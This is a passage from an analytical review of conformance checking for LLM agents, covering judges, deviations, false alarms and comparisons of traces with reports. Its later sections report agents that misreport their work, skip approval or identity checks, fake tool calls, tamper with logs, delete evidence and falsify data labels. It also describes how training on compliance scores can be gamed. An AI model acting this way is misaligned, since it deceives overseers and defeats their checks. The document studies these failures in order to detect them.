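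The results therefore depend heavily on the judge. To test it, an expert reviewed 120 runs of gpt-5.4-mini, and the judge agreed with the expert on 106. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge rejected 4 runs that the expert accepted and accepted 10 that the expert rejected. This suggests that the judge was slightly too lenient, so the true number of violations could be higher. But the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower. When gpt-6-astra replaced gpt-5.6-sol as the judge on 720 of the runs, the share that passed both checks changed only slightly, from 13.9% to 14.7%.

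The choice of rules mattered more. By default, the agent prepares a draft and the runtime submits it after the customer confirms. In a comparison with gpt-5.4, the agent could submit requests itself, and the number of runs that passed both checks fell from 25 to 1. The number rose to 22 after the researchers removed the rules about how submission should work, so those rules accounted for almost all of the drop.

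A single failed requirement, however minor, also fails the whole process check. The 14% therefore comes from a much stricter measure than a weighted compliance score like the one in *AgentLTL*, where a run can break a rule and still score 0.9. A false-pass doesn't prove that an agent broke the law, because the researchers translated the regulations into criteria themselves and software engineers reviewed the result.

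### Finding deviations with discovered models

The studies above started from a written description of the expected behaviour, but Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, in *COMPASS* (2025), started by discovering what their agent did and then used the result to improve its prompt. The agent answers questions about semiconductor companies by writing database queries. It has three tools: search finds an entity, describe retrieves facts about it, and query runs a finished query. They asked it 69 questions ten times each, for 690 runs per prompt.

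Researchers converted the runs to event logs and charted which tool followed which, separately for successful and unsuccessful runs. In the unsuccessful runs, the agent more often went straight from `search` to `query` without first using `describe` to learn how the data was organised (14%, compared with 9% in successful runs). Many of these early queries were guesses, and the agent then alternated between searching and querying to correct them.

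Dorsch and colleagues added a list of allowed and restricted actions to the prompt, along with the agent's limit of ten cycles. The share of early queries fell from 10% to 5%. They also measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well the returned results match the correct ones. Questions are harder when the answer requires following more links in the data:

| Links to follow | Original prompt | Prompt with restrictions |
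|---|---|---|
| one | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| two | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| three | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| four | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Dorsch and colleagues think the prescribed steps made the agent more reliable but also more rigid, which may explain the decline on the hardest questions.

The drop in early queries is good evidence that the agent responded to the new instructions. The evidence that early querying caused failures is weaker, because in that comparison the agent itself decided which runs had succeeded. The study also used the same 69 questions to find the problem and to test the solution, and reported no significance test for the F1 scores. The improvements might therefore be smaller on new questions.

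Vu and colleagues applied discovery and conformance checking to 371 runs of their coffee shop system, all using GPT-4.1. The conformance view showed an order agent that omitted the calculate_total call. It also showed a barista agent that skipped the preparation-time estimate and then remade an item at a point where the specification did not include that step. In alignment terms, the two omissions are model moves and the remake is a log move.

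These examples show that an analyst can find such deviations in an ordinary process mining display. They don't show how common the deviations are, because Vu and colleagues induced some of the failures, such as hallucinations and loops. They could have compared the check's results with a record of those induced failures, but they did not measure how many the check found or how many false alarms it raised.

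Eighteen practitioners gave their opinions after using the agents and exploring the dashboards. Fifteen reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 13 rated the insights helpful or very helpful. When asked which insights were most valuable, 14 chose the variants (the different paths that agents took) and 8 chose compliance. Eleven of the 18 described themselves as beginners with AI or had no experience with it. The ratings show interest in the method, but nobody tested the participants' decisions, so they don't show whether it would help them find faults.

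### Process mining and simpler measures

Only two of these studies use conventional process mining software. Dorsch and colleagues prepared their logs with PM4Py and used a related toolkit to visualise the discovered models, but they compared the models by inspection and calculated no fitness score. Vu and colleagues used process discovery, variant analysis and a conformance view, but did not name the conformance algorithm or report a score. *AgentLTL* uses declarative rules and builds on Declare, but has its own language and checker. Liu and colleagues use three short formulas, and *CXBench* combines hand-written rules with a language model.

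None of the five gives a fitness score from token replay or alignment. Cho and colleagues calculated fitness, but it could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. So there is still little evidence on how well these more elaborate techniques diagnose faults in real agent runs.

For a fixed list of four phases, Liu and colleagues' formulas are nearly as informative as an alignment, except that they ignore repeats. Petri nets would be more useful for procedures like those in *AgentLTL*. In the example with the numbers 8, 3 and 6, a net could put each number on its own parallel branch and require only that tool_d come last. It would accept both b b c d and b c b d, but would still reject a run in which the agent added up the results before the other calls had finished.

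## When is a deviation a fault?

Suppose the shop uses its stock check to confirm that a returned item is back in the warehouse, and a refund run leaves the trace a b d e f. An alignment reports one skipped step, the stock check (c). Very different events could lie behind that report:

| What happened | How to read the flag |
|---|---|
| the customer kept the item and now has the money too | harmful departure |
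| the item happened to be back already | harmless departure |
| the order was for a download, so there was nothing to return | sensible adaptation |
| a developer had renamed the stock tool, so the mapping dropped the call | error in the mapping |

The reference workflow can be at fault too, as when the refund net flags a correctly declined refund.

All four runs in the table produce the same five letters, so they can't be told apart from the trace alone. The form of a deviation doesn't show whether it is a fault either. Hosseinpour studied how experienced auditors categorise 62 deviations and found that the main groups were missing, reordered and duplicated activities, but a duplicate can be anything from a second stock check to a second refund.

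### An order for the questions

Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, drew on 32 papers and on interviews with practitioners to work out what an analyst should ask about a deviation, and in what order:

1. Is the log wrong? A logout without a login is impossible, so it points to a recording error.
2. Is the process model wrong, outdated or meant for a different process?
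3. Is the case a justified exception? An invoice normally needs a purchase order, but a tax payment doesn't have one. Events outside the organisation's control can also justify an exception.
4. How does this behaviour affect compliance, the outcome, performance and the predictability of the process?
5. Would a response be worth its cost?

The analyst stops at the first question that settles the case. For example, if the agent did a stock check under a new tool name, the analyst doesn't need to ask whether skipping the check would do harm. The first three questions concern a single run, while the last two concern all runs with similar behaviour.

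A deviation can also be an improvement, in which case Grohs and colleagues recommend adopting it into the standard process. For example, if the agent sensibly skips the stock check for downloads, the shop should add a branch to the net that allows this.

Eight practitioners tried the framework on invented cases and found it easy to follow. The researchers did not score the practitioners' classifications, so the trial gives little evidence about accuracy. Grohs and colleagues dropped intent from their list of factors because people with good intentions may not foresee the consequences of what they do. The same caution makes sense for agents, since a plausible reason in the model's reasoning text doesn't make an unapproved payment acceptable.

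### Should an adaptive agent have to follow the workflow?

A shop uses an agent partly because the agent can handle cases nobody planned for. Vu and colleagues argue that such agents inherently vary in their behaviour, and they want a theory of acceptable variance to separate adaptive problem-solving from non-compliant drift. On this view, strict conformance is the wrong standard because it penalises the agent for the flexibility that makes it useful.

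Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their coding experiments, calling strict compliance "neither necessary nor always beneficial". The patch-first order that Devstral-small ignored does seem to have suited it poorly, since the model solved somewhat fewer bugs under that order. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs, which were likely to come with enough information to find the faulty code.

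The models solved some bugs only when they had no plan. On these bugs, the standard plan had led them to write incorrect reproduction tests and then keep changing their patches to pass those tests. Without the plan, they skipped the reproduction test and patched the code correctly.

The evidence on step order is weaker than it looks. Devstral-small works in the same order without any plan, so it may have defaulted to that order rather than responded to a flaw in the new one. GPT-5 mini's behaviour looks more like adaptation because it varied with the difficulty of the bug, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether skipping reproduction helped on those bugs. They also warn that some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data. Plans that left out a phase often did harm, and GPT-5 mini's success rate fell sharply when the plan omitted validation.

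An agent's mistakes are also easier to undo in coding, because a developer can test the finished patch and discard it if it fails, whereas a shop may not get its money back. *AgentLTL* gives the example of a medical triage agent that skips a check for contraindications (reasons a treatment could be dangerous for the patient). Skipping the check is a mistake even if the agent's recommendation turns out to be right.

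One good outcome is weak evidence that a deviation is low-risk. Suppose a manager would reject one refund in twenty. If an agent issues ten refunds without approval, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the manager would have approved all ten. The shop could wrongly conclude from these runs that approval is unnecessary. Asking for a customer's consent has a further justification, because the customer has a right to decide even if they would have said yes.

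So the shop needs to separate mandatory steps from advisory ones, which prompts often mix. In *Willful Disobedience*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did arithmetic in its reply 11 times instead of using the required calculator tool. If the sum is right, the shortcut may even seem useful, since it saves time. In the same tests, o4-mini changed customers' accounts 7 times without first verifying who they were. Both models broke an instruction, but few companies would treat the two violations as equally serious. The paper recommends policies that mark which instructions are binding and which are guidance.

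A mandatory step can have exceptions. For instance, a hospital may let a doctor open a restricted record in an emergency and explain why afterwards. A shop that wants such an exception should write it into the workflow, along with the later review, so that the agent doesn't have to invent one.

### Steps that lose their point when done late

To decide whether two steps must happen in a set order, the analyst can ask what the first step would still achieve if it came second.

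| Step | If it comes too late | Order |
|---|---|---|
| approval | the manager can ask for the money back but cannot stop the payment | mandatory |
| eligibility check | it finds the mistake after the shop has paid | mandatory |
| contraindication check | the patient may already have taken the drug | mandatory |
| reproducing a bug | the agent has to restore the old code to see the test fail | usually advisory |
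| notification | the customer learns about the refund an hour later | usually advisory |

By this criterion, the late approval in T2 is a fault. The manager's signature is in the database, but it did not influence the payment. A reproduction test that comes after the patch is less serious, because the agent can still run it on the old code. Adaptation is therefore easiest to accept when someone can undo the action.

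A step can also come too early. In an insurance task from *CXBench*, gpt-5.4-mini recorded two required notices for a draft request. The agent then produced a corrected draft, which the runtime submitted. The outcome was right, but the run failed the process check, partly because the agent had not clearly connected the notices to the new draft. How serious this is depends on what the agent corrected. If a manager approves a €40 refund and the agent then corrects the amount to €400, the approval doesn't cover the payment, but it probably does if the agent only corrects the spelling of a street name.

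*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) applies this distinction to agents that act on outdated information. Its paired scenarios separate changes that make the planned action wrong from changes that don't affect it. A guard that blocks every action based on outdated information will stop many harmless ones.

### Grading by cost

Some deviations matter more than others, so the shop may want to score them instead of sorting them into two categories. It could assign a penalty of 5 to skipping approval or adding a refund, 1 to skipping the notification and 0.1 to an extra stock check. The refunds manager should set these penalties before anyone looks at the runs, or the manager will be tempted to excuse whatever the agent already does.

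The shop should compute the alignment with equal costs and only then grade the deviations. Otherwise, the costs can change which explanation of a run the reviewer gets. In the alignments of T2, giving a skipped approval a higher cost than the other moves made the program report an early refund and no skipped approval. A reviewer who filters for skipped approvals would then miss T2.

### Near misses on data conditions

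Violations of rules about amounts and times can also vary in degree. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* gives the example of a medical guideline that allows at most five hours between two procedures. An ordinary check accepts 4 hours 59 minutes but treats 5 hours 1 minute the same as ten hours. The paper replaces this all-or-nothing cost with a membership function, which gives each value a cost between 0 and 1.

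Suppose the shop requires approval only for refunds above €100. A simple graded cost for an unapproved refund would be

cost = (amount − 100) / 100, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

An unapproved refund of €101 then costs 0.01, and one of €900 costs 1.

Grading can also change the explanation in a useful way. In the paper's loan process, a fraud check is required only for loans above €10,000, but staff checked one loan of €9,950 and another of €2,000. In each case, either the check was unnecessary or it was right and the amount was unexpected. All-or-nothing scoring gives both explanations a penalty of 1. Graded scoring gives the second a lower penalty for the €9,950 loan, which is just under the threshold and which a suspicious employee may have had good reason to check.

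Graded costs suit guidelines better than they suit hard limits. Fifty unapproved refunds of €101 would have a total cost of 0.5, half that of the single €900 refund, although the shop would have paid out €5,050.

### Severity tiers and repeated runs

An average can hide a serious fault among many good results. *Willful Disobedience* therefore gives its critical checks a weight of 3, important ones 2 and low-priority ones 1, and caps the total at the lowest critical score:

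total = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

If one critical check scores 20 out of 100 and seven low-priority checks score 100, the weighted average is 76 but the overall score is 20.

This works only if the tiers are right. The tool assigns tiers to whole groups of rules, and the output group, which is always critical, includes style rules. In one airline run, four subjective or overly polite phrases lowered that group's score, and therefore the total, to 85. Rules about the order of steps, such as verifying identity before changing an account, are in the middle tier and don't cap the total. Assigning a tier to each rule would work better.

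The tool grades forbidden transitions more sensibly, because the grade depends on how far the agent got. An unapproved refund that went through counts as worse than one the agent attempted and then corrected.

Severity can also determine what the runtime does. In *AgentLTL*, each rule the runtime can enforce has a level, and the response ranges from logging the violation to blocking the call. *AgentLTL* warns that stopping a run partway can itself cause harm. If the runtime ended T2 as soon as it detected the unapproved refund, the customer would have the money but no notification, and the manager would never get the late approval request.

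Repeating the same case helps to distinguish a recurring deviation from a chance one. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) ran two of its agents three times each with unchanged settings and measured how well the results agreed. If the refund agent skips approval in three out of three runs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an agent that skips it 5% of the time would do so in all three runs only once in 8,000 sets. Three runs without a skip are weak evidence that the agent reliably seeks approval, because an agent that skips it 60% of the time still has a 6% chance of seeking it in all three. Over thirty runs, an agent that skips approval 10% of the time has only a 4% chance of never skipping it.

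How often a deviation occurs is better evidence of its cause than of its severity. A frequent deviation suggests a problem in the prompt, the tools or the reference workflow. An unapproved payment is still serious if it happens rarely, and preventing it may require a block at the payment step.

### False alarms and the work of reviewing them

If 20 of 1,000 refund runs contain a harmful deviation and another 150 contain a harmless one, a checker that detects deviations perfectly will flag 170 runs, only 12% of which contain a harmful one. At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer will spend about 28 hours on them, including 25 on harmless deviations.

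Auditors already have this problem. *Towards Full Population Testing in Auditing* (Laghmouch, Depaire and Jans, 2024) says that conformance checking produces many deviations, of which only a few are relevant. *Categorizing Identified Deviations for Auditing* (Hosseinpour and Jans) finds the output too large for an auditor to inspect. In a discussion on the BPM Conference website, Jans says that auditors must either find another way to handle the volume or go back to sampling, which conformance checking was supposed to replace.

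Real checkers also make mistakes, and a few recent studies of agents have measured these errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor at 120 points in agent runs where a violation was under way and 120 where none was. The monitor caught 107 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alarms at the 120 points without a violation, so 96% of its alerts were correct.

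That percentage depends on half of the test points being violations, but in the shop only 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful. If the monitor performed equally well there, with one decision per run, it would catch about 18 of them and raise about 41 false alarms, so only 30% of its alerts would be correct. When the monitor could block actions, it also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agents completed, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

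Other monitors may raise many more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, the shop would get 287 false alarms from its 980 runs without a harmful deviation. There seem to be no comparable figures for token replay or alignments on agent runs, but Zheng and colleagues compared methods on synthetic traces with uncertain event labels. Standard alignment found the largest share of the deviations but produced the most false positives, so a poor mapping is likely to add to the reviewer's work.

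In such studies, a harmless deviation may not count as a "false positive". In *Willful Disobedience*, human annotators checked 13 flagged violations and found no false positives, though the sample is small enough that the true rate could still be about 20%. More importantly, they were checking whether the agent had broken the rule, not whether this mattered. The radiology study similarly defines "block precision" as the share of blocked actions that would have violated the reference, so a checker could have perfect block precision and still mostly stop harmless actions.

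Sometimes the record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide whether a deviation is a fault. *SLBench* (2026), a benchmark for how agents follow written skill instructions, gives these cases a separate verdict so that gaps in the record don't count as faults. Someone still has to decide how to handle these cases. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, agents completed just 76.7% of harmless tasks when the monitor had only part of the record and blocked every unknown case.

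Grouping similar flags greatly reduces the work of reviewing them. In 449 of the 723 violations that *Willful Disobedience* reports for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. A developer who decides once whether the rule against this matters has dealt with 62% of the flags. Flags should be grouped by activity as well as by the form of the deviation, or repeated refunds will be grouped with repeated stock checks.

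Filtering by severity saves even more time but can hide real faults. Suppose the shop's reviewer looks only at deviations that involve approval or payment. This filter keeps 18 of the 20 harmful runs and 30 of the 150 harmless ones. The reviewer now has 48 flagged runs to check, 38% of them harmful, and needs 8 hours instead of 28. But the 122 hidden runs include two harmful ones, which could well be data exports like T4 that touch neither approval nor payment. Checking a random 20 of the hidden runs has a 30% chance of finding at least one of the two. Checking 60 raises the chance to 74% but adds ten hours to the original eight.

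## What does the check add to the agent's own report, and what can it miss?

A reviewer who opens a flagged run has both the trace and the agent's closing message. Suppose that in T1, the refund without approval, the agent wrote "Approval obtained, refund issued." The trace contains no approval, so the reviewer has to work out whether the trace or the message is wrong.

The trace deserves more trust than the agent's report because the runtime records each call when it executes it, whatever the model writes later. The model writes its closing message at the end of the run, and it can write "approval obtained" even if it made no corresponding call. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents, which write their own plans and final reports but not the log of their calls. Wang and colleagues' monitor likewise records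 operations where the agent framework executes them, without asking the agent to describe its work.

The closing message is still useful, because it can contain reasons and admissions that the trace lacks. Comparing the two gives four cases:

| | The agent reports a deviation | The agent reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **The check finds a deviation** | "I paid without approval because the approval system was down." The reviewer can go straight to whether the exception was justified. | "Approval obtained." Either the message is false, or the trace lacks an approval that took place. |
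| **The check finds none** | "I asked for approval of €40 but refunded €400." The check has a gap, or the agent is mistaken. | Neither source gives a reason to look further, but both may have missed something. |

For T1, the reviewer should look in the approval system. If it has no request for order 4417, the payment was unapproved and the message would have hidden that. If the manager approved the refund in a chat that the runtime doesn't record, the message is true and the shop needs to fix its log.

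In the €40 case, the trace a b c d e f conforms because it contains only activity names. The agent's admission gives the shop a reason to inspect the arguments of the calls and shows what its check cannot detect. Admissions can be wrong too. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on false completion reports, also covers the reverse error, in which an agent completes a task without claiming to have done so. It does not treat a mismatch between report and trace as evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

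### How often agents misreport their steps

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five tasks that each required reviewing every file in a collection, such as a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

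| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| read something from every file | 366 |
| left files unread and disclosed it | 152 |
| left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 |
| left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 |

Of the 1,140 runs, 774 (68%) were incomplete, and the agent's report was misleading in 622 of those (80%). That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports left the gap out (54 runs), and the other 8 made false claims. Claude Opus 5's reports on incomplete runs always addressed coverage, disclosing the gap in 25 runs and denying it in 36.

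Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that read something from every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but readers of their reports knew that the review was partial.

These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

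Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied ordinary work instead, in 5,851 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents. On average, an agent mentioned 9% of its actions in its final report. Much of this omission is unavoidable because the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. The false claims they found by hand are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed code change) when it had only inspected existing work.

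The study draws no conclusion about how common such claims are. A language model rated 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but it agreed with hand coding on only 56% of a sample, and its errors usually favoured the agent.

They also asked whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it. If so, the closing message for T1 would tend to resemble the refund workflow, and reports would be least reliable in the runs that a conformance check exists to find. Their score for this drift is

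drift = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R, P and L are the sequences of action types in the report, plan and log, and |R| is the length of R. LCS is the length of the longest series that two sequences share in the same order. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

The score rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55, but part of this rise is built into the formula. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any series that the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log, so the score cannot be positive. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it appears.

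Users also complain that agents misreport their own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 679 user reports (10.3%) as cases in which an agent misrepresented its own actions. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files but had left one of them unchanged. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. Both figures are shares of known problems, so they don't show how often runs end with a false report.

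AI companies now also test whether models misreport their work. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older model GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. It also failed ten times as often to acknowledge that a search tool was unavailable. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and does not expect the rates to match ordinary use. In the earlier GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI estimated from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not correct for comparing many behaviours at once.

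### Testing an answer against the record

A closing message can also contain facts that the agent never looked up. The *AgentLTL* rule described earlier counts an answer as grounded only if every name and number in it appeared in some tool output. Three models each answered 160 questions about 16 Python projects, twice with the default prompt and twice with the strict one, which told them to give evidence or decline to answer. The runs produced 1,917 valid traces.

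| Prompt | Model | Grounded, correct | Grounded, wrong | Not grounded, correct | Not grounded, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| default | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| default | Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| strict | Qwen3.5-9B | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| strict | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
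| strict | Gemma-4-31B | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

Overall, about 36% of the answers were correct but not grounded, and only 2% were both correct and grounded. The models may have remembered these projects from their training data. Under the default prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular projects to 24% for the least popular, which is consistent with that explanation. However, popular projects also differ in size and complexity, which could also explain the drop.

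A grounded answer can still be wrong, as about 93% of Qwen3.5-9B's were. Refusals also count as grounded because they contain nothing to look up.

The language model that judged the same traces agreed with the rule on 77.6% of them, which sounds good until one allows for chance. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. Two unrelated tests with those rates would agree on

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754

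of the answers, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.776 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.754), or only 0.09.

*AgentLTL* attributes the low kappa to this imbalance and suggests that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The numbers don't fit that explanation. They imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both tests, so roughly three-fifths of those the judge accepted had failed the rule. Either test could be at fault. Until someone compares both with careful human judgments, a failed grounding test is a reason to read the trace but doesn't prove that the agent made something up.

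### When is the record independent?

The trace is a second source only if the agent has no control over it. An agent with command-line access may be able to edit a log file stored in its own workspace. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluator METR of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

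*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows why it helps to keep a record that the agent cannot change. In module shadowing, a program loads a file in place of the software library with the same name. Agents triggered planted code this way in 62 trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 of their final reports, and in some reports they falsely denied that the code had run. Some agents deleted or overwrote the file that the code had left behind, but a separate log of the file system preserved the evidence.

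The activity labels must not come from the agent's descriptions either. Suppose the shop gives the agent a tool named log_step, and the agent calls it with the text "approval obtained". The runtime records the call, but the event shows only that the agent made the statement. If the mapping labeled this event as step d, it would copy the agent's report into the trace, and the check would then compare the report with itself.

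*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) treats the agent's reflections and tool inputs as internal evidence and tool outputs as external evidence. For the refund agent, the approval request is internal and the manager's recorded decision is external. The shop should therefore count d as complete only when the approval system returns a decision.

The same caution applies to reasoning text. Vu and colleagues store it in the same log as the tool calls, where it may look equally reliable. But if the model writes "the manager has approved this" in its reasoning, the log proves only that the model wrote it. Reasoning text is more useful when it contradicts the final report. In the module shadowing trials, agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of the 62 runs, but mentioned it in only 13 final reports. A lack of suspicious reasoning is less informative, especially since OpenAI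 found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning.

Finally, someone has to finalize the reference workflow before reading the agent's account. A reviewer who has read a plausible reason for skipping approval may be tempted to make approval optional, which would make T1 conform. Smyth and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by listing the planted defects, and the lines needed to find each one, before they ran any agents.

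Even a record that meets these conditions can share an error with the report. If the approval tool returns "approved" for a request that no manager saw, the trace will contain an approval and the agent will honestly report one, because both rely on the same faulty tool.

### What a clean result leaves open

A conforming trace shows that the recorded calls, as labelled, fit the workflow. It doesn't include actions taken outside the recorded tools. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for agent systems, gives the example of an instruction to investigate a failed deployment, which can lead to file reads, network connections, credential use and configuration changes. If the agent does all this in one script, the trace may contain a single event, "run script". The data export in T4 could be missing from the trace for the same reason if the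 agent exported the customer's record from a script whose permitted purpose was to look up the order.

Sub-agents create similar gaps. Coding tools store their sub-agents' activity in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records separately before measuring which files a run had read. Without those records, a sub-agent's work would be missing from the trace, and the main agent's summary might be the only evidence of it. That summary may repeat sub-agents' claims that the main agent hasn't checked. Anthropic acknowledges in a system card, cited by Smyth and colleagues, that Claude Opus 5 can do this. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues compared agents that had to use sub-agents with agents that were not allowed to. Delegation improved coverage, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports.

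Sharma and Shah also point out that a trace may contain every call without showing which delegation each call belonged to. If the shop authorises one sub-agent to issue refunds and another only to answer questions, the reviewer needs to know which one issued the refund.

The agent can also make a required call without achieving the step's purpose. It may send an approval request with no amount or reason, or request approval for the wrong order. If the mapping checks only the tool's name, it records each of these as d, just as it would a proper request. In the file reviews, 17.8% of the runs that read something from every file read less than half of the lines. A workflow that only required the agent to open each file would have passed all of these runs.

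OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes a failure that is harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script only assigned the expected answer. A trace with a step named "run verification script" would have shown nothing wrong.

Rules about arguments and results can catch an empty approval request or a mismatched amount. They help less when the content looks valid but is false. In a test described in GPT-6 Astra's card, the company Apollo Research gave models a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. A false label has the same format as a true one, so someone has to compare it with the data to catch the error.

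Harm can also happen within the allowed workflow. A thief who has taken over a customer's account might request a refund, pass the eligibility check and get a busy manager's approval. The trace is a b c d e f, which conforms, but the shop has paid the wrong person. *AgentLTL* similarly notes that perfect compliance does not make a harmful procedure safe. The check can also miss intent. OpenAI notes that actions alone may not show whether a model did poorly on purpose or lacked the ability to do better.

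Outside records can reveal some of what the check misses. If the shop compares its traces with the payment provider's statement each day, it will find refunds that bypassed the recorded tools. A manager can also read the full records of a small random sample of conforming runs, including what the agent wrote in each approval request.

### Training agents on the compliance score

Developers can also use the check to train an agent, by rewarding it for runs that follow the procedure. *AgentLTL* tried this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, with 300 examples. Half of the reward came from the compliance score and the rest from the correct answer and similarity to the gold trace. The model improved considerably:

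| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| patterns not used in training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| familiar patterns with new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the original model often cycled through the tools without making progress. The gains on unfamiliar patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned something more general than a few fixed sequences. It still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

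The experiment covers one small model and artificial arithmetic tools. Correct answers were part of the reward, so the results don't show what training on compliance alone would do. Arithmetic is also a favourable case because a call with the wrong numbers usually leads to a wrong answer and loses reward, a safeguard that approval requests lack. If the score counts only whether the agent sent a request before the refund, "please approve" gets the same score as a request that explains the case, so the agent may learn to send requests without giving reasons.

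An agent can satisfy some rules without doing its task. An agent rewarded only for grounded answers could earn the full reward by refusing every question, and a refund agent could satisfy "approval before any refund" by never issuing refunds. *AgentLTL* also rewarded correct outcomes, which removes these particular shortcuts.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that a similar process may explain false completion reports. If graders see only the final report, a confident claim of complete work may score higher than admitting a gap. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete file reviews.

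Letting the grader inspect the trace makes a false claim of "approval obtained" easier to catch, but it also gives the agent a reason to make the trace look right, as the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident illustrate. A shop that trains its agent on one set of rules should therefore audit it with rules it kept out of training, for example by checking whether managers could have made a decision from the approval requests they received. Otherwise, a rising compliance score could mean that the agent follows the procedure better or that it has learned to satisfy the checker.

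### Does the check recover what agents leave out?

No published study seems to measure how many undisclosed deviations a conformance check recovers. Smyth and colleagues come closest. They found 622 runs in which the file records showed unread files that the agent's report did not disclose. But they checked for only one requirement, that the agent read something from every file, and did not check the order of steps. They also use the file records to define which reviews were incomplete, so they cannot measure how many incomplete reviews those records missed.

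Measuring recovery would require a third source that shows which deviations took place. Researchers could plant deviations in the runs or keep a separate record, like the file-system log in the module shadowing trials. They would then take the deviations missing from the agent's report and count how many the conformance check finds in the ordinary trace. For the refund agent, the payment provider's statement and the approval system could serve as the third source, but they would not show a data export like the one in T4.
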